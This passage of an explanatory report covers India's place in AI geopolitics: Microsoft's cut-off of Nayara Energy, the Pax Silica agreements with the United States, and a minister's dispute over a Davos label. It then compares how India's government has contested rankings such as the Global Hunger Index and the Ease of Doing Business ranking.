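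Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to act, since the sanctions came only from the EU (Oladimeji, 2025, *Microsoft Cuts Off Cloud Services to Nayara Energy*). But Microsoft also does business in Europe and has to consider European law. An Indian customer of a global company may therefore lose a service because of a dispute with a government that is neither its own nor the supplier's.

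Microsoft restored the services by 30 July and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running (Lokmat Times, *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case*, 2025). Services resumed just before the Delhi High Court was due to hear Nayara's petition, and the court then closed the case (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, 2025).

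Sharma's example was correct in its main point, though these reports do not confirm the detail "within seconds". The case did not involve an AI model. Nayara also had to cut refinery production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, not to the loss of Microsoft's software.

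Sharma also said that two judges of the International Court of Justice had faced the same treatment. He probably meant the International Criminal Court, a separate court in the same city, because the United States sanctioned several of its judges in 2025.

### Smith's answer

Bremmer passed the question to Smith, the president of Microsoft, which had cut Nayara off. Smith did not mention the case. He said governments should reach agreements that "take that off the table", and compared a cut-off with a tariff, which raises the price of goods but leaves them available. He said countries would need more local control, local suppliers and local partnerships, as well as assurances of supply like those Microsoft was discussing with India. When Bremmer asked him to rate the urgency of the problem from one to ten, he said five.

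A company facing a 50 per cent tariff can pay it while it looks for another supplier, but a company that loses its email and files may have to stop work the same day. That is a good reason to treat cut-offs separately from tariffs in trade talks.

Microsoft's assurance would protect India less than an agreement between governments, because the American government could order Microsoft to break its promise. Anthropic objected to the American order in June but obeyed it. A contract can give an Indian customer compensation or notice, but it cannot allow an American company to ignore its government. Local control helps more if an Indian company owns the servers and can keep them running on its own.

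### Al-Falih's case for keeping options open

Al-Falih told the panel that nobody knew who would be ahead in AI in four or five years, so Saudi Arabia invested with American, Chinese, Japanese and Korean companies to protect what he called "optionality". He accepted that American companies were currently ahead, but he expected AI to become a commodity that countries trade, as they do oil.

When Bremmer asked whether he felt geopolitical pressure over these investments, Al-Falih answered that Saudis were "the owners of our own destiny". But a buyer can keep several suppliers only if each tolerates the others, and Saudi Arabia still needs American permission to buy the best chips. In November 2025 the US government authorised the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

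India could follow the same strategy more easily with models than with chips. A company can keep an American model, a Chinese one and an Indian one ready and send work to whichever is available, though it must test all three. It has far fewer choices for the GPUs that run them. India has also looked to Europe. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said in June 2026 that France and India were exploring closer cooperation on AI, according to *National Security vs AI Access* (Kapoor, 2026).

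### What India has signed

The most important agreements have been with the United States. Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025. India joined on 20 February 2026, the last day of its own AI summit and a month after the Davos panel. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie India, Bhandari (2026) found the speed of the decision more surprising than the decision itself.

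| Date in 2026 | Step | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Pax Silica Declaration | Shared aims for reliable supply chains |
| 20 February | India–US AI Opportunity Partnership | Rules that favour innovation, and faster building of trusted AI systems |
| June | Second Pax Silica summit | US plans for a $50 million cargo-checking platform and a training scheme, and the spoken assurance to Krishnan |
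| 15 November | San Francisco Declaration | Joint protection of sensitive technologies and infrastructure |

PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative* describes the partnership as a bilateral addendum to the Pax Silica declaration. Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, rejected "weaponised dependency" at the New Delhi ceremony. The US government restricted Anthropic's models less than four months later.

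Pax Silica grew quickly. The think tank ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. Only ten countries, including India, signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, according to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026). The signatories intend to set up working groups on supply chains, innovation and protecting technology from misuse. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join later, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026).

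None of this guarantees India chips or models. The small Indian news site Makhana Mornings pointed out in *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) that the November text gives India no investment or manufacturing contract and no automatic access to controlled technology. The text also does not name China or list forbidden suppliers, so on paper India can still use a Chinese open-weight model or buy Chinese electrical equipment for a data centre. That may become harder as the working groups turn general aims into rules, since Seth describes the aim of Pax Silica as supply chains free of China.

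### How much room is left?

Analysts mostly see India moving closer to the United States. In *India and the United States*, a brief for a research institute in Singapore, Raja Mohan (2026) argued that the February agreements helped renew a technology relationship that had suffered in 2025, when Washington imposed tariffs of 50 per cent on many Indian goods. He expected closer integration in chips and computing to affect the balance of power in Asia.

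Others doubt that Pax Silica has achieved much yet. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found no clear, practical partnerships between governments and companies to support its aims, and called for some to be in place by its first anniversary in December 2026. If none are, India will have gained little security of supply, though it will not have given up much freedom either.

India has some bargaining power. American companies want its customers and engineers, and have promised tens of billions of dollars for data centres there. In a long cut-off, American companies would lose a great deal of business and Indian companies would be pushed towards Chinese models. This gives Washington a reason to keep its promise to Krishnan, though the same considerations did not prevent the order in June.

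By October 2026, Vaishnaw was describing India's position more cautiously than he had in Davos, where he said that India would not need to depend on any particular country. He told a Bloomberg conference that technology supply chains would continue to span many countries and that India was strengthening its resilience to shocks from abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Vaishnaw Warns Of Global Turbulence From AI Disruptions, Financial Risks* (2026). India still depends mainly on one country for advanced GPUs.

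## What followed, and why do governments contest rankings?

The IMF does not appear to have changed its index after the Davos panel. Georgieva praised India's approach to AI in New Delhi a month later. Indian officials kept citing India's third place in Stanford's ranking, and by November Vaishnaw was describing leadership in AI applications as a goal. Research on international rankings helps explain why he disputed a passing remark. A poor rank can hurt a government with voters, investors and its own officials, and people remember a label like "second grouping" more easily than a score of 0.49.

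### Reactions in India

Much of the Indian coverage took the minister's side. In Northeast Herald's *'Second group? no chance'*, the news agency IBNS wrote that he had strongly rejected Georgieva's assessment. Politicians outside his party were also proud of the Stanford rank. Three weeks before the panel, Priyank Kharge of the opposition Congress party, the IT minister of the state of Karnataka, had promoted it on social media, according to Lokmat Times' *India jumps to No. 3 on Global AI Vibrancy Index*. Kharge also had a local reason to celebrate, because Karnataka's capital, Bengaluru, is the centre of India's software industry.

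Four days after the panel, Rao (2026) defended Vaishnaw in *How To Think About India's Place In The AI Race*, an essay in the magazine Swarajya. Rao thought it would have been absurd for a minister to list his country's weaknesses in Davos, but described them in the essay for Indian readers. For example, Tata Consultancy Services was earning $1.8 billion a year from AI, while its rival Accenture had booked $3.6 billion of generative AI work in 2024. Rao also noted that India ranked tenth on the Tortoise Global AI Index, another comparison of countries. Rao worried most that a good performance abroad would make Indians complacent at home.

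*India's AI Vibrancy Is Real*, a commentary published in The Wire after the February summit, was harsher. Written by a fellow at the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi, it said that "India is no AI superpower as yet" and that the country had fewer AI researchers than Britain or France. It put India's data-centre capacity at 1.3 gigawatts, against 9.5 in China and 38.7 in the United States. It also said that American rules limited India to 50,000 GPUs, but Washington had withdrawn those rules nine months earlier.

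Both writers, one defending the minister and the other criticizing him, blamed Georgieva for the label, unaware of the denial that NDTV had already reported.

### Georgieva in New Delhi

*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that India presented itself as a counterweight to the United States and China at the AI Impact Summit in February, and that the focus shifted from AI's possible dangers to spreading its benefits. The Wire complained of chaotic management and of an exhibitor who had presented a relabelled Chinese robot dog as Indian. At the summit, Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 GPUs for the shared pool within weeks.

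Georgieva had told an interviewer in Davos that she was "very, very excited" about the visit, according to Free Press Journal's *India Emerges As Major AI Force Backed By Reforms & Digital Infrastructure* (2026). South Asian Herald's *IMF Chief Kristalina Georgieva Says AI Could Boost Global GDP* reported that she congratulated Vaishnaw by name in her speech on 19 February, along with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and said that the spirit of India's approach set it apart.

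According to the IMF summary of the speech, Georgieva recalled that India's drug industry had made HIV medicines far cheaper, and urged India to share "practical Indian AI" in the same way. American and European researchers had developed most of those medicines, so she was praising India for spreading a technology, which is valuable but different from what Bremmer meant by making AI. She also worried that AI might replace call-centre workers and IT graduates. India's software and outsourcing companies employ large numbers of both, and Vaishnaw was counting on that industry to sell AI services to the world.

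At a panel the next day, she said countries that moved fast on digital infrastructure, skills and adoption could do twice as well as those that did not. She said she had come to Delhi to embrace India's proposal for "democratizing AI", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

Her clearest endorsement is in Business Today's *What IMF chief said on inequality, job disruption, and need for AI* (2026). The interviewer described an AI arms race in which the United States, China and India were taking different paths, and asked whether India's was the right one. "For India, this is the right way," she answered. Her reasons were the digital identity system India had built for 1.4 billion people and its AI models for particular sectors, such as health care and education. She thought other developing countries might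 find India's approach more useful than the American or Chinese one.

This was a judgement about India's strategy, which could suit the country whatever its rank. Her praise for India's digital systems is also consistent with its low IMF score for digital infrastructure, because that score depends largely on basic access. To protect workers from AI, she recommended Denmark's approach, which combines a flexible labour market with support for people who lose their jobs.

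### The index and the official claims

By early December 2026 the IMF had not announced a new edition of the index, new criteria or country groups. The disputed label had never been part of the index, so the IMF had nothing to withdraw. Vaishnaw had not challenged any particular indicator.

Indian officials kept using Stanford's ranking. In February the Press Information Bureau repeated that India was in the top three. Vaishnaw's ministry also published Digital India's *Encouraged by the Government's initiatives, the private sector is increasingly investing*, which ranks India third for "AI competitiveness and ecosystem vibrancy" but does not mention that its score was just over a quarter of America's. The June story about J.P. Morgan's similar ranking, *India Top AI-Ready Nation, Least Concentrated Equity Market*, did note that India was still far behind the top two in overall capabilities.

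On 6 October, the World Bank's acting country director called India one of the "top 10 leading emerging-market performers on AI readiness", according to Business Standard's *India among top 10 emerging markets in AI readiness* (2026). Georgieva had said something similar in Davos when she listed India among emerging markets with comparative strength. India could belong in both the "top 10" and the "second grouping", even though the first sounds like praise and the second like a demotion.

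A month later, on 6 November, technology shares fell worldwide because investors feared stricter AI regulation after the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections. When a reporter asked whether this was an opportunity for India, Vaishnaw called the industry "very tumultuous" and said that India remained focused on becoming the world's AI application capital, according to Rediff's *India Focused On Becoming World's AI Application Capital* (2026).

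*AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026) reported that only 3.5 per cent of Indian firms paid for AI software or subscriptions, against 23.1 per cent in the United States. Firms can use free tools, so the gap in use may be smaller. India could also sell AI applications abroad without using many at home, as its software companies have long done with other technology. But Vaishnaw had told the Davos panel that India's focus was diffusion, and the 3.5 per cent figure is weak support for that.

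### Why a label matters to a minister

In *Politics by Number* (2015), the American political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons argued that international indicators work as social pressure. An organisation that publicly grades countries can make governments care about their grades even if it has little power to punish them. The pressure can come through several channels:

- Voters and opposition parties can use a bad grade as evidence that the government is failing.
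- Investors and foreign governments can use it to decide where to put their money or whom to work with.
- Officials care about their professional reputation, and a grade shows which department is responsible.

All of these applied to Vaishnaw. He was defending his own department's work in front of possible investors, two months after the opposition had used the IMF's "C" against the government.

Kelley and Simmons tested their argument on the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking. The first edition, in 2001, graded 82 countries in three tiers. In the early years, the department graded only countries where it had evidence of a significant number of victims, about 100 or more, so researchers could compare graded countries with ungraded ones. To study how soon each country made trafficking a crime, Kelley and Simmons used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country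 without such a law will pass one in a given year. As an invented example, if 10 of every 100 graded countries without a law pass one in a year, and 5 of every 100 ungraded countries without a law do, the hazard is twice as high for the graded group.

They found that countries were more likely to criminalise trafficking if they were in the report, and also if they were on its watch list, a warning grade just above the bottom tier. The watch-list result is the better evidence for social pressure because being on the list brought no immediate penalty, whereas a country in the bottom tier could lose American aid.

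The study has two main weaknesses. First, American diplomats may have pressed the same countries in private, and a United Nations treaty adopted in 2000 was encouraging governments to pass the same laws. These influences are hard to separate completely with any statistical model. Second, a new law does not show that the police enforce it.

A moderator's remark has much less influence than an official grade repeated every year. But a minister can dispute a label on the spot with almost no effort, and doing so gets harder once newspapers and consultants have begun to repeat it.

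### The Global Hunger Index

India's government has fought harder over the Global Hunger Index, which the Irish charity Concern Worldwide and the German charity Welthungerhilfe publish. In 2023 India ranked 111th of 125 countries, and the government called the index flawed. The index divides each of four figures by a fixed upper limit, multiplies by 100 and takes a weighted average. A higher score means more hunger. India's result was:

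| Indicator | India's figure | Upper limit | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who are undernourished | 16.6% | 80% | 1/3 | 6.9 |
| Young children too short for their age (stunting) | 35.5% | 70% | 1/6 | 8.5 |
| Young children too thin for their height (wasting) | 18.7% | 30% | 1/6 | 10.4 |
| Children who die before the age of five | 3.1% | 35% | 1/3 | 3.0 |

The total before rounding is 28.7, which the index classes as "serious", a category that runs from 20 to 34.9.

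The government objected that three of the four indicators are about children and cannot represent the whole population. This is a reasonable criticism of the index's name, because those three indicators supplied about three-quarters of India's points, and disease and poor sanitation can stunt a child who has enough to eat.

The Indian government's second objection was that the undernourishment figure came from an opinion poll of only 3,000 people. The publishers replied that they had used the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's estimate, not the poll. Even a random poll of 3,000 people would measure a rate of 16.6 per cent to within about 1.3 percentage points, and an error of that size would change India's score by only half a point.

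The government also said its own monitoring system had found wasting in less than 7.2 per cent of children. That figure would lower India's score to 22.3, which would move it ahead of Pakistan, 102nd with 26.6, but leave it in the "serious" category. The monitoring system covers children registered at government childcare centres, who may not be typical. The government's national household survey of 2019 to 2021 had found wasting in 19.3 per cent of children, slightly more than the figure in the index.

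### Ease of Doing Business

The Indian government took the opposite approach with the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, in which India rose from 142nd in 2014 to 63rd in 2019. Modi set a target of reaching the top 50. *The Power of Ranking* (2019), by Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, describes a campaign across several ministries and a ranking of India's own states that passed the pressure down to local officials.

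Some of the reforms were real, including a new bankruptcy law in 2016 and an easier process for getting construction permits. But the World Bank relied on answers from lawyers, accountants and other professionals about a hypothetical company, and in India it covered only Delhi and Mumbai. A government could therefore gain many places by changing procedures in two cities. India rose from 181st to 27th for construction permits in two years, yet in 2019 it was still 163rd for enforcing contracts, which depends on the country's slow courts.

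Changes in method also helped India rise in the World Bank's rankings. In 2018 Divyanshi Wadhwa and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, recalculated the rankings with a consistent method. They concluded that most of India's celebrated jump from 130th to 100th came from the changes in method rather than from reform. Stanford also revised its AI ranking, which makes India's rise there hard to interpret.

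The government complained that the hunger index relied on too few people and did not represent the country. Those complaints applied at least as well to the Ease of Doing Business ranking, which the government promoted. Its objections to the hunger index had some merit, but it seems to have looked for flaws mainly when the result was bad.

The World Bank ended the ranking in September 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries, not including India. Investigators from the law firm WilmerHale reported that Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had pressed staff over China's place in the 2018 edition, where China ranked 78th instead of 85th. She denied wrongdoing. By the time of the report she had moved to the IMF, whose board concluded that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her in her post. When Vaishnaw disputed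 India's rank beside her at Davos, Georgieva already knew from this affair how much governments care about rankings.

### Two readings of the reply

Vaishnaw's ministry had already answered a question about the IMF index by citing Stanford's ranking. In November 2024, two members of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, asked whether India was 80th on the index and what the government thought about it. The ministry replied in writing that "the most reliable ranking in AI" placed India among the top countries, and cited Stanford's figures for AI skills and vibrancy. It did not mention the IMF or point out that India was actually 72nd on the index.

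This supports the view that Vaishnaw was choosing the index that favoured India. The members' question had also listed the four dimensions of the IMF index, so his ministry knew the criteria that he claimed in Davos not to know. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, gave the answer, and Vaishnaw may never have read it, but the ministry was already in the habit of replying to one ranking with another.

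Vaishnaw's reply can be defended as a fair correction because Bremmer's label was undefined and wrongly attributed. Vaishnaw had only a few seconds to respond, and silence would have looked like agreement. He at least cited a published ranking, while Bremmer cited no evidence.

Vaishnaw was right to reject the label, but he did not define his replacement either. He could have objected to the IMF's reliance on opinion surveys and asked Bremmer which countries were in the first group and why.
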